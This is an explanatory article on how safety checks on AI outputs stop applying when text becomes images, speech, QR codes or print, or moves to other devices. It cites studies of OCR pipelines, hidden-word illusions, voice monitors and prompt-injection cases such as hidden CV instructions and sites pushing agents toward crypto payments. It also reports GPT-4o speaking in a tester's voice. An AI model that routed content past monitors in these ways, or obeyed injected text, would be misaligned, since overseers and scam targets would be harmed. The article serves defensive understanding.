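# How AI outputs pass out of reach of safety checks when they change form or device

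## Where output checks sit, and three ways they stop applying

Companies that run large AI models put automatic safety checks around them. Some check what the user asks. Others, called output monitors, inspect what the model produces and can block, change or flag it. An output monitor that sits where the output leaves the company's own system is an exit check. Anything that inspects the content later, such as an email service's fraud filter or a warning feature on a phone, is a downstream check.

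An exit check reads content once, in one form, but people and programs can pass the content on afterwards. A user might copy a chatbot's paragraph onto a poster, an app might read it aloud, or a program might extract a web address from it and open the page. The words may then reach their receiver (the person, program or machine that finally interprets them) in a form the exit check never handled and on a device where the check doesn't run. How much that matters depends on which later checks exist and what they can read.

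### The path of one output

In a customer-service app built on a commercial model, the model writes its answer on the AI company's servers, and the exit check runs there too. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a check that evaluates each answer together with the question behind it, because some answers look harmless alone. Exit checks also cover images and speech. In ChatGPT's image generator, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a monitor checks the prompt and any uploaded pictures, then the finished picture before the user gets it. For voice, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run during the conversation and can interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

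The next place for a check is the app that displays the answer, where safety depends largely on the developer. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation tool for text and images. It warns in its guide that the model "still generates normally" when the tool is on, and advises developers to look at the results before showing anything to a user, leaving them to decide what to block. Google's *Safety settings* page for Gemini models lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. All are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later, on the reasoning that the model's inherent safety covers most uses. The only protections developers cannot turn off are the built-in ones against core harms, such as content that endangers children.

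The answer may leave the app over a network, by email or through a messaging service, and the service's operator may filter messages for spam and fraud, whether or not AI produced them. The receiving device may run its own check. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a model on some Android handsets that processes the audio of a suspicious call and warns the owner if the caller's speech patterns resemble fraud. Google gives no separate figures for AI-made speech. The content finally reaches whoever or whatever uses it, such as a person who pays a bill, a program that runs a command or a printer, and often no check runs there.

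A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for stacking safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. Stacking helps only to the extent that the safeguards can process the content's format, so even five text filters in a row can't check a sound file.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

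Most of these monitors are classifiers, which are models that take in content and return a number for how likely it is to be harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool gives a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. To block anything, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the program acts. Google's filters rate content as having a negligible, low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, and the developer decides whether blocking starts at low, medium or high. The rating measures likelihood, not severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", though most people would find the slashing worse.

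At any threshold, a classifier misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones. Suppose an app sends out 10,000 messages, of which 100 are scams and 9,900 are harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 90 of the scams and 99 of the harmless messages. Its detection rate, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 90%. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 1%. Even with these respectable rates, more than half of the 189 flags are wrong, because harmless messages are so much more common than scams. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 might catch 97 scams but increase the false alarms to 495, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

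Anthropic's published figures show how low a false alarm rate can go. In a month of traffic on one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, its system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000. A cheap first classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, so the first can afford many false alarms without annoying anybody. (Anthropic also reports a "detection rate" of 0.005 per thousand queries. That is a different quantity: the one serious weakness that its testers found in 198,000 attempts.)

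OpenAI's image card gives enough data to estimate a rough detection rate for pictures. On prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden images, the larger Images 2.5 model gave a safe picture 77.0% of the time, the safety system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% came through as unsafe pictures. The system therefore stopped about 95% of the cases that didn't end in a safe picture. That rate ranged from over 99% for sexual content to about 78% for "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", the category that seems most likely to cover fraud. The prompts were deliberately hard, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, and they were all bad requests, so they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a successor, Images 2.6.

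Errors are harder to count when answers are streamed, meaning the user sees the answer as the model writes it. A classifier that waits for the whole answer may return its verdict after the user has read the harmful part. One that judges the unfinished answer can stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one too late, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) explains. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a guard that works sentence by sentence, therefore measures the share of unsafe answers caught within the first few sentences, and counts a safe answer as a false alarm if the guard flags it at any point. The false-alarm rule is strict, since a guard that wrongly flagged 1% of sentences, independently of each other, would interrupt about 18% of safe twenty-sentence answers.

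### Three ways coverage ends

These rates all assume that the classifier receives content in a form it can read. A check's coverage is the set of forms and places in which it can recognise what it is meant to catch. If 40 of the 100 scams in the earlier example were sent as sound files, they would never reach the text classifier. It would still flag 54 of the 60 scams it reads, or 90%, but its detection rate across all 100 would fall from 90% to 54%. The drop would not appear in a rerun of its usual benchmark, because the classifier itself would be unchanged.

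Here the check stops applying because the content changed form. A text classifier only takes in text, so it can't check a sentence that has been turned into an image. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) lists several widely used guard models, including WildGuard and ShieldGemma, as text-only, and more recent ones, such as Llama Guard 4, as able to read images. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, training a guard on 181,000 samples of text, image, video and audio.

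The alternative is to convert the content back into text and run an ordinary text classifier on it. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts pictures of words, and transcription converts speech. OpenAI uses transcription in the exit check for its video generator Sora 2, where safety models check frames of the finished video and a transcript of its sound. The conversion is the weak point, because the classifier checks the transcript but the receiver hears the sound. In a forum post headed *Bug Report*, a developer described a voice model that spoke stretches of nonsense missing from the logged transcript, two or three times in about two weeks of testing. This is one person's anecdote, and the extra speech was gibberish, but a monitor that checked only the transcript would have missed that speech whatever it contained.

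Coverage can also end when a program acts on the output. An answer may contain a web address that a messaging app automatically fetches to show a preview, or a command that other software runs. The classifier checked only the text, but the program can then send a network request or delete a file without anyone reading the text first. OpenAI's moderation tool partly addresses this. When a model calls an outside tool, the moderation tool checks the arguments the model passes and the results that come back, provided they appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names and descriptions. When an answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the full text, so an app that acts on the first half does so before there is any score.

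The remaining way is a move to a device with other checks, or none. Downstream checks are patchy in ways that have nothing to do with the content. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says the call warning works on the Pixel 6 and later in the United States, but only on the Pixel 9 and later in the United Kingdom. A British owner of a Pixel 8 doesn't have it; an American with the same handset does, after switching it on, because the feature is off by default. (The page says the feature works only on Pixels, whereas Google's post on its Android scam defences extends it to the Samsung Galaxy S26 series in the United States.)

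### One scam sentence in five forms

An invented example shows how these gaps fall in practice: "We are holding your parcel. Pay the £2 release fee today at parcel-fee.example."

While the sentence is text, every check on the path can at least process it. It is less certain that any of them will flag it, because it looks much like a real courier's notice. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for fraud. The nearest is "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, but this sentence is the scam itself. A monitor that reads both the request and the answer has more evidence if the user asked for a fake courier notice. Once the message is delivered, the scam detection in Google's messaging app can read it on the recipient's phone, in the countries and languages where Google offers the feature.

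Text-only filters can't check the same words in a picture unless someone runs OCR first. OpenAI's moderation tool accepts pictures, but "illicit" is one of its text-only categories, so a picture without accompanying text gets a score of 0 in that category. That 0 means the tool has not assessed the category, but it looks the same as a clean result unless the developer also checks the field that lists which kinds of input each score applies to. The monitor inside ChatGPT's image generator is better placed because it checks both the request and the finished picture.

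The moderation tool doesn't classify audio, so it can't check a spoken version of the sentence until someone transcribes it. GPT-Live's own checks do cover the speech it generates. If somebody plays a recording over an ordinary phone line, the only check left is the one on the recipient's phone. That check applies only if the phone and country are supported, the feature is on, and the caller isn't in the owner's contacts.

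A QR code would normally hold only a web address, with the sentence on the page it links to, so a filter that reads text finds nothing. Some email services now decode the image. The *MDO QR Code Phishing Datasheet* says Microsoft's filter extracts the address from the code and runs it through existing link checks, and a longer Microsoft post says this happens while the message is passing through the mail system. A code on a sticker avoids this check because it never passes through a mail filter. Microsoft built the feature to counter QR phishing, fraud in which a code leads to a deceptive page, and the evidence behind it covers attacks in general, with no separate count of AI-made ones.

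Last, someone prints the sentence and tapes it to the door of a block of flats, where every passer-by can read it. A filter can check the sentence again only if a resident photographs the notice and software on the phone applies OCR to the photo.

### Two neighbouring problems

None of this required a jailbreak, which Anthropic describes as a technique that gets around a model's safety guardrails and draws out harmful information. A large literature deals with jailbreaks. But a model that writes notices for couriers will write the parcel sentence without one, and the problem begins after the sentence is written.

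Hidden messages are also a separate matter. A sender hides one message inside another, for example in the word choices of a bland email, and only a recipient who knows the method can extract it. In the parcel example, the content is in plain view of the receiver, such as a tenant reading a notice or a phone camera decoding a QR code, and only the check fails to read it.

### Who causes the crossing

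Ordinary users presumably move AI outputs to another form or device mostly for convenience, such as when they print a recipe or have an article read aloud on the bus. A check that blocks them raises a false alarm. Users with bad intent do the same things deliberately to get past the checks. The provider has some ability to stop them, because their requests may reveal their intent and it can close their accounts. According to OpenAI's image card, the company suspends some accounts that show ongoing patterns of misuse.

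A third party can also cause the crossing through prompt injection, which steers an AI system with instructions hidden in material it reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. The text works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of words, with no firm boundary between them. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, reports a harmless demonstration. He and his collaborators gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with an extra problem that was invisible on the page but available to software extracting the text. Both assistants solved the hidden problem. The parcel picture has the opposite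 problem, because a person can read its words but a text filter can't.

It is still hard to say how common malicious prompt injections are. Google searched a public archive that takes in two to three billion web pages a month but leaves out most social media. Most of the first hits were false alarms, often research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. The genuine cases were largely pranks, attempts to promote a business and notes telling AI systems to stay away. Few were malicious, though that category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler has since found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

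Prompt injection by a third party is hard for an output monitor to handle. The user's request is honest, so reading it alongside the answer reveals less about the attack, and closing the account would punish the victim. An injection may even work without any direct input from the user, as Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the vulnerability, and advises designers to limit what the system can do once someone has misled it.

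## Words drawn as pictures

If someone turns the parcel notice into a picture, most image filters will find nothing to flag. Developers train a typical filter on pictures labelled as violent, sexual or harmless, and it learns which shapes, colours and textures go with each label. A white card with a line of black type has no blood or bare skin in it. The filter treats a card demanding a £2 release fee much like one saying happy birthday, because they differ only in the arrangement of thin black strokes.

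A monitor has to extract the words from a picture before it can assess them, usually with an OCR pipeline. One program finds the areas that contain text, a second transcribes them, and a text classifier scores the transcript.

Errors compound across the steps. Suppose that, out of 100 pictures of scam notices, the first program finds the text in 95. The second transcribes 90% of those correctly, which leaves about 86, and the classifier flags 90% of the correct transcripts. The pipeline then catches about 77 of the 100, even though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time. This simplified calculation assumes that the classifier never flags a garbled transcript and that errors are independent, but small or slanted type probably causes errors at both of the first two steps. Longer words are also more likely to be garbled. If OCR gets each letter right 98% of the time, it gets a whole ten-letter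 word right only 82% of the time.

AI-made pictures add an error of their own before any of this starts, because the image generator may misspell the word while drawing it.

### Offensive words in generated images

Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, measured how much detection is lost when toxic words are drawn as pictures. They built a benchmark called ToxicBench from prompts that lead image generators to draw insults, slurs and sexual terms. Detoxify, an open classifier for toxic language, flagged every word as plain text. The researchers then had five generators draw the words and ran three checks on the pictures. Two were filters for unsafe scenes: a research detector with several output categories, and the filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The third used OCR to extract the text and then ran Detoxify on it.

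| Generator | Research scene detector | Stable Diffusion's filter | OCR plus Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16% | 46% | 91% |
| SD3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| Infinity | 10% | 31% | 65% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| SDXL | 7% | 27% | 50% |

Detoxify had caught all the words as text, so the misses in the last column come from errors in drawing the words and reading them with OCR, not from gaps in Detoxify's vocabulary. FLUX spelled words most accurately of the five models, and the OCR pipeline also did best on its images.

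Somewhat surprisingly, a scene filter caught 46% of these images. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, the model underneath Stable Diffusion's filter. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, which often repeat words visible in the picture, so it presumably learned to read some text, though nobody trained the filter to do so.

Misspelling explains many of the OCR pipeline's failures. The paper shows pictures from SD3 whose transcribed text got a toxicity score below 0.1, although any reader would recognise the insult. A text classifier learns from examples of how people write offensive words, and a swapped or missing letter can turn a familiar word into fragments that rarely had that meaning in those examples. A person can work out the intended word from its other letters and the rest of the sentence, as with a notice that reads "Pay the £2 relaese fee". Some classifiers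 tolerate misspellings better than others. A spelling corrector between transcription and classification might help, but it could also change harmless words into offensive ones.

The 50% figure for SDXL probably makes the pipeline look worse than it is, because SDXL spells badly and the comparison starts from the words in the prompts. A word too mangled to read therefore seems to count as a miss, just as a word with one wrong letter does, although only the second can offend anyone. This problem should affect FLUX much less, so the 9% that got through there is more worrying. The table has no false alarm rates, so it doesn't show how often the pipeline would block a harmless poster.

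Even a perfect transcript of the words in an image leaves out the picture around them. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which is a disease when it appears on a hospital wall but can be a sexual remark about an ethnic group next to certain people. A classifier that receives only the two words cannot distinguish these meanings. For the same reason, a phrase can pass a check on the prompt alone and then become offensive in the scene the generator draws.

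Kumar and colleagues also tried to stop the generators from drawing offensive words at all. They adapted AURA, a method that damps the neurons most active when a language model writes toxic text, and Safe-CLIP, which retrains the part of the generator that interprets the prompt. Both damaged harmless words almost as much as offensive ones. AURA raised a measure of change in the lettering by 2.56 for offensive words and 2.20 for harmless ones; Safe-CLIP raised it by 2.77 and 2.75. The researchers then retrained the prompt-reading part on offensive words paired with similarly spelled harmless ones. They report that this suppressed the offensive text and kept the overall quality, but the method doesn't carry over directly to newer designs such as Infinity.

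Platforms that check uploaded pictures may do worse than the OCR pipeline. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six moderation classifiers on 23 pictures that displayed only a slur or a piece of hateful slang. The team made these pictures itself, to use as source material for AI-generated ones. Three of the six classifiers flagged at most one picture, and one of those three, Google's SafeSearch, flagged none. The best classifier, Q16, flagged 16. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 15, a higher rate than the same kind of filter achieved on ToxicBench, perhaps because the lettering was clean or the words were different. Twenty-three pictures is a small sample, but SafeSearch's score of zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

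### Better lettering, and more of it

All five of the ToxicBench generators date from 2023 or 2024, and image generators have become much better at spelling since. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) listed "reliably incorporating text into images" among the new generator's abilities. A year later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) added dense text to the list, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reported progress in other scripts.

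If the pattern in the table holds, cleaner lettering should make the OCR pipeline more accurate, but it also gives the pipeline more text to check. An infographic may contain 300 words with one harmful sentence among them, and a classifier that scores the whole transcript at once may give that sentence too little weight. Both the OCR and the classifier also need to support the script in the image. A monitor with an English-only classifier could transcribe a threat in Thai perfectly and then give it a meaningless score.

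Independent measurements are slightly out of date. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested five open generators, including FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the old SDXL, with their external filters off. Eight people labelled 1,500 of the resulting pictures, and the paper compares their labels with the results from three moderation tools: ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation tool and Amazon Rekognition. When the tools flagged a picture they were usually right, but they missed a substantial part of the harmful ones and were particularly weak on hate speech and stereotypes.

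That is only indirect evidence about drawn words, because the results don't separate pictures with words from pictures with symbols. The instructions for writing the hate prompts mentioned slurs rendered as text as well as swastikas and burning crosses. The labellers also agreed less about hate speech than about sexual content, scoring 0.61 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so some of what the tools "missed" is material on which reasonable people differ.

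### What the system cards report

OpenAI's cards describe a monitor that is a multimodal model, which takes in pictures and text together, rather than the three-step pipeline. It can in principle process a caption and the scene around it at the same time, as the yellow-fever case requires.

Neither card gives a detection rate for drawn text, so it is harder to tell how well the monitor reads captions. OpenAI reports its results for Images 2.5 by type of harm. In the hate category, the safety system stopped about 97% of the cases that didn't end in a safe picture, by the same rough estimate that gave 95% overall. But the card doesn't give the number of those test pictures that contained words, and a monitor could reach 97% by catching symbols and caricatures, even if it read words badly.

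OpenAI comes closest to measuring whether its monitor can read text in images in its biology tests. For Images 2.0, testers asked for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be of possible help. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images and tested the monitor on 772 such pictures. It found detection and precision "comparable" to those of its text monitors but did not publish the numbers. A useful infographic of this kind has to rely heavily on its labels and steps, so the result suggests that the monitor can read dense text on a subject OpenAI has prepared it for. The test gives little evidence about whether the monitor would catch other kinds of harmful text, such as a fake courier notice.

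For Images 2.5, the company had the generator answer existing biology and cybersecurity test questions inside a picture, showing its working and a final answer. Graders scored only the answer drawn in the image. This measures the generator's knowledge rather than the monitor's performance, but the method would also work well for testing a monitor. Testers could have the generator draw harmful texts with known text-filter scores, then count how many the image monitor still flags. ToxicBench did this with single words, and a version with whole sentences would be closer to what current generators produce.

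If a user types out the sentence that should appear in the picture, a text filter can also check the prompt before the generator draws anything. OpenAI published results for both checks on Images 2.0, using test prompts that produced 685 policy-breaking pictures in the standard mode. The image check caught 87.3% of them, the prompt check would have caught 77.2%, and the two together caught 96.1%. That is close to the roughly 97.1% expected if the checks failed independently, and each check caught most of the pictures that the other missed. This supports keeping a text check in front of an image check.

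The prompt check did much worse in the "thinking" mode, where the model can search the web and plan the picture before drawing it. It caught 47.8% of the 464 violating pictures, while the image check caught 76.9% and the two together caught 87.5%. One possible reason is that the model composes more of the content itself in this mode. If a user asks for "a poster about the new delivery rules" and leaves the wording to the model, the prompt doesn't contain the text that will appear on the poster, so the prompt check can't examine it. But OpenAI also trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, and it produced far fewer violations (6.7% of pictures, against 22.0%). The remaining violations may have been the hard cases. The published figures are consistent with either explanation.

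Some commercial image editors seem to give too much weight to the wording of a request and too little to the uploaded picture. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) paired safe and unsafe uploaded pictures with neutral and harmful editing requests. When the request was harmful, Google's and OpenAI's systems allowed safe and unsafe pictures at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. When it was neutral, the gap was 13 to 16 points. An automatic moderation score rated an unsafe picture with a neutral request as worse (0.195) than a safe picture with a harmful request (0.113), yet the systems' decisions followed the wording of the request. The examples are sexual and violent scenes, so it is a guess that pictures of written words would be treated the same way. The guess is plausible because someone who uploads a finished harmful notice and asks for a brighter background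 has typed nothing suspicious.

The volume of pictures limits how thoroughly a provider can check each one and how high an error rate it can accept. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports a total of 4 billion images a week. At one false alarm in 2,000, the rate Anthropic reported for its text checks, a provider would wrongly block two million of them each week. Images 2.6 can also make GIFs, where a caption may appear in only some frames, so a monitor that samples a single frame could miss it.

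### Safety training that stays in text

Besides using filters, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that can both write and draw might refuse more reliably in one form than in the other. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested 15 such models on 6,802 items. They started with descriptions of harmful results and built several tasks around each one. The picture tasks were drawing from a text prompt, editing an image, combining two images and editing over several turns. Three AI models graded the results, and their ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.96).

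GPT-5 broke policy in 26.4% of the text-to-image items and 6.2% of the text-to-text items. The two rates come from different harmful requests, so they don't quite show that GPT-5 is four times as unsafe when it draws as when it writes. Tasks share targets only with other tasks that have the same kind of output. The 781 picture targets cover seven categories of harm and are each turned into four tasks, while the 1,226 text targets cover nine categories and are each turned into three, for a total of 6,802 items. The picture requests may be easier to satisfy, or the graders may judge a picture more strictly than a paragraph.

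The other models faced the same two sets of targets, so a difference in difficulty should affect their scores too. Gemini 2.5 scored 44.0% on pictures and 36.4% on text, a much smaller gap than GPT-5's. An open model called Nexus-GEN scored about the same on both (42.6% and 43.1%). These results would be hard to explain if the picture items were simply four times as easy to get wrong. More likely, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5's text are unusually strong, and its picture safeguards don't yet match them. How much of the 20-point difference comes from that is unknown.

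A low violation rate can also be misleading. Show-o, another open model, had a violation rate of 0.0% when it answered questions about images, but it hardly ever refused. Its average risk rating was 1.00, on a scale where a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1. Its answers may have been harmless because it couldn't follow the requests.

Comparisons among the picture tasks are more reliable because those tasks share the same targets. GPT-5's rate rose from 26.4% when it drew from a prompt to 34.8% when it had to combine two images. In the two-image items, each input looks harmless alone, so a check that examines inputs one at a time will pass them. UniSAFE doesn't treat pictures of words as a separate category, but a harmless photo and a harmless phrase that together make a threat would fit the same pattern.

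Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, suggest that safety training in text may not carry over to pictures, one reason being that models can draw some things they can't describe. The researchers named this after aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain damage. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe the same posters in writing. The drawings got about 6% of the checked details wrong, and the descriptions about 45%. In describing the second Harry Potter poster, the model gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added characters who aren't on the poster.

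Film posters are a special case because websites show them far more often than they describe them, so the team also trained two small open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, on material it fully controlled. The models learned to draw 600 invented people from their names, each with a particular eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory. They drew the faces accurately but did barely better than guessing on written multiple-choice questions about a named person's eye colour. In a second experiment, Janus-Pro learned made-up words for shapes, colours and positions. It put objects in the right place in about 97% of its pictures but did worse than chance when asked what the position words meant.

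The safety experiment used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The researchers first taught Janus-Pro an obscure phrase for feet, then trained it, using only text, to refuse requests for such pictures. It refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word but 24% of those that used the obscure phrase. The model could still draw feet, and had mostly learned to refuse requests containing particular words.

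The team itself planted the phrase in a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and refusal rates varied a lot between training runs. The poster result also comes from only one product, because Gemini and Grok couldn't reproduce the posters well enough to be included. These results show that the gap can exist, but not how often a real provider would encounter it. Even so, a monitor that checks the finished image doesn't depend on which phrase produced it, while a safeguard that asks the model what it is about to draw could get a confident but wrong answer.

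### Messages visible from across the room

Drawn words don't have to look like writing. In 2023, a picture of a busy street at night became popular online because the arrangement of people's clothes spelled "OBEY". Anyone can read the word without a key by stepping back or shrinking the image.

Qu and colleagues, who presented their study at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025, tested whether moderation tools notice hateful versions of such pictures. They used Stable Diffusion to blend 62 messages (23 slurs or slang terms and 39 images of hate symbols) into 30 ordinary scenes, such as forests and deserts. Three members of the team then inspected all 1,860 pictures. They saw the message at once in 1,031 and after blurring or shrinking the picture in another 540, which left 1,571 hateful images. The inspectors had a list of the messages to look for, so people without it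 would probably notice somewhat fewer.

Q16, again the best of the six classifiers, flagged 20.9% of the pictures with hidden words and 24.5% of those with hidden symbols. None of the others flagged more than 4%. Stable Diffusion's own filter flagged 15 of 23 plain pictures of words, but only 3.3% of the illusions. Nine vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, did no better than 10.2%. When the researchers asked them to describe any hidden pattern, they failed even on simple digits.

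The tools did poorly even on pictures where people saw the message immediately. For hidden words, Q16 flagged 23.4% of the obvious ones and 19.1% of the subtle ones. Qu and colleagues attribute the failure to the part of these systems that turns a picture into numbers, which responds mainly to fine detail such as leaves, windows and faces, and misses patterns that span the whole image.

The best simple remedy they found was to blur the picture and then increase the contrast, which improved detection significantly. This removes the detail and leaves the large letters visible, much as stepping back does for a person. A monitor would have to check both the original and the blurred copy of every picture, because the blur would also erase small print like the line in the parcel notice.

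## Words spoken aloud

The usual check on a model's speech resembles the OCR pipeline for pictures. A speech recogniser transcribes what the model said, and a text classifier scores the transcript. OpenAI used this method for GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT's voice mode. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes running the company's existing moderation model on transcripts of both the user's speech and GPT-4o's, and blocking the reply in certain high-severity categories. The method saves money because the company can reuse a classifier it has already trained on text.

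How much the method misses depends partly on how the system produces speech. In the older design, a language model writes a script and a separate program reads it aloud, so a monitor can check every word before anyone hears it. GPT-4o generates sound directly, so there may be no finished script to check, and the monitor has to recover the words from the sound. The developer whose voice model spoke nonsense that never appeared in the transcript ran into this problem.

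### What a transcript leaves out

Most obviously, a transcript omits whose voice spoke the words. During testing, GPT-4o once shouted "No!" and then continued its sentence in a voice resembling the tester's. A text classifier reading the transcript would not have flagged it. Similarly, a parcel notice is more persuasive in the voice of the recipient's daughter, even though the words are the same.

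OpenAI built a separate classifier for GPT-4o that compares the model's voice with a list of approved voices while it is speaking, and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match. In internal tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

Those are good numbers, but wrong voices are presumably much rarer in real conversations than in the tests. If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, but only one in a thousand real conversations does, there would be roughly 42 false alarms for each correct one.

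A model can sound threatening even when it uses an approved voice. Zhu and colleagues, who built the GuardReasoner-Omni guard, list hostile tone, urgency and background sound among the things lost in transcription. For example, "We know where you live" is alarming when a stranger whispers it, even though the same words are reassuring from a delivery driver who has been before. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that erotic or violent speech can be more harmful than the same content in text, and decided to restrict it. But the check it described looked for erotic or violent language in a transcript of the user's request, so it couldn't detect how the model delivered its answer.

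A scream or other wordless sound leaves a blank in the transcript, or at best a label such as "[scream]" if the recogniser supports one. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents, OpenAI's limits on erotic and violent speech did not cover nonverbal vocalisations or sound effects. OpenAI built filters to block music, though, and told the model not to sing in the early release of its voice mode.

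Many speech recognisers produce a single line of text, so when two people talk at once, the transcript may omit one of them or merge their words into a sentence that nobody said. SACRED-Bench, one of the datasets on which Zhu and colleagues trained their guard, contains overlapping voices and non-speech sounds that researchers combined to test AI models. The dataset covers audio given to a model, but a generated podcast with two hosts could cause the same problem for an output monitor.

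The recogniser also gets words wrong. Transcribing "can't" as "can" reverses a safety warning, and transcribing a harmless name as a slur causes a false alarm. Even a correctly transcribed web address can get past a link filter. The recogniser may write the address in the parcel notice as "parcel fee dot example", which the filter wouldn't detect as a link, although a listener would know what to type.

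OpenAI says its latest voice model identifies letters and numbers more reliably, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a Chinese news report. The improvement is in how well the model understands its users, so a monitor that transcribes the model's replies benefits only if its own speech recogniser improves too.

### A verdict after the words

Reading the parcel notice aloud takes about seven seconds at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. The first sentence, about holding a parcel, is harmless, and the web address comes at the end. As with streamed text, by the time a monitor has enough evidence to flag the notice, the listener has heard all of it.

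With text, a program can hold back each sentence until a guard has checked it. *SentGuard* describes a guard that checks one chunk while the language model writes the next. Each check takes 36 milliseconds on average. A typical answer in the test had 16 chunks, so stopping to check each one would add 576 milliseconds in total. Checking during writing cuts the added delay to 36 milliseconds, at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

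This should suit the older kind of voice system well, because speaking is much slower than writing. At 40 tokens a second, a language model writes a ten-token chunk in a quarter of a second, but a synthetic voice takes about three seconds to read it aloud. After a short pause at the start, the guard has plenty of time to check each chunk before the voice reads it.

Checking output sentence by sentence is harder when a model generates speech directly. *SentGuard* covers only text, and notes as a limitation that harmful content in audio may unfold continuously, without clear sentence boundaries. The guard uses punctuation to find those boundaries, which speech lacks. A monitor could instead split the audio at pauses or at fixed intervals, but splitting it every two seconds might separate "never" from "mix these chemicals".

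Holding speech back until it has been checked also makes conversation worse. GPT-4o replied in 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as a person. If a model generates speech only slightly faster than the speech is played, waiting for a complete six-second sentence means several seconds of silence. A developer has to choose between an awkward pause and letting some unchecked speech through.

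The choice matters less for long answers. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe text answers within two sentences, and on average it had processed between 5% and 27% of an answer when it first raised an alarm. Interrupting a ten-minute explanation after twenty seconds would prevent most of the harm, even if the guard let the opening through. The choice matters more for a scam notice or a threat, which may be over in one sentence.

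False alarms are also more annoying in speech, because stopping speech mid-sentence is more noticeable than delaying a line of text. SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. If a voice guard did the same, with independent errors, more than half of conversations with ten safe answers would include at least one needless interruption. The real figure should be lower, since ordinary conversation is probably easier to judge than these benchmarks.

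### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's 2024 tests give some reason to think that safety training carries over from writing to speech. The company converted its existing text tests into audio, played them to GPT-4o and scored the replies. The share of replies that were not unsafe was 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio, and the share that avoided needless refusals was 0.89 in text and 0.91 in audio. Safety training carried over better here than in the picture experiment, where a model learned to refuse a word but would still draw what the word meant.

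However, the scoring used transcripts, so it measured only whether the words were safe. OpenAI warned that transcripts miss background noise, sound effects and unexpected voices. It had also seen anecdotal evidence that safety weakened when the incoming audio had noise or echoes, or when someone interrupted the model.

Interruptions are a normal part of using current voice models. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, so it has to choose continuously whether to keep speaking. OpenAI designed GPT-Live's safety system to be on par with the one for text, with some additions for voice. The system can interrupt a reply, end the call, steer the answer in a safer direction, or show written support resources on the screen. For biological and chemical risks, automated monitors can also degrade the service for people who repeatedly misuse it.

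OpenAI doesn't say whether these live checks work on the sound, a transcript or both, and it gives no detection rate. Its reported tests cover the models' own behaviour. In one, the company transcribed recordings from users who had agreed to share them, generated replies and judged whether they were safe. It chose cases that its older voice models had handled imperfectly. GPT-Live generally did as well as those models or better, apart from two small declines that weren't statistically significant. Testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour, including scams and impersonation, worked with the system-level protections switched off. That is a sensible way to test the model's training, but it can't measure how often the live checks would catch a failure.

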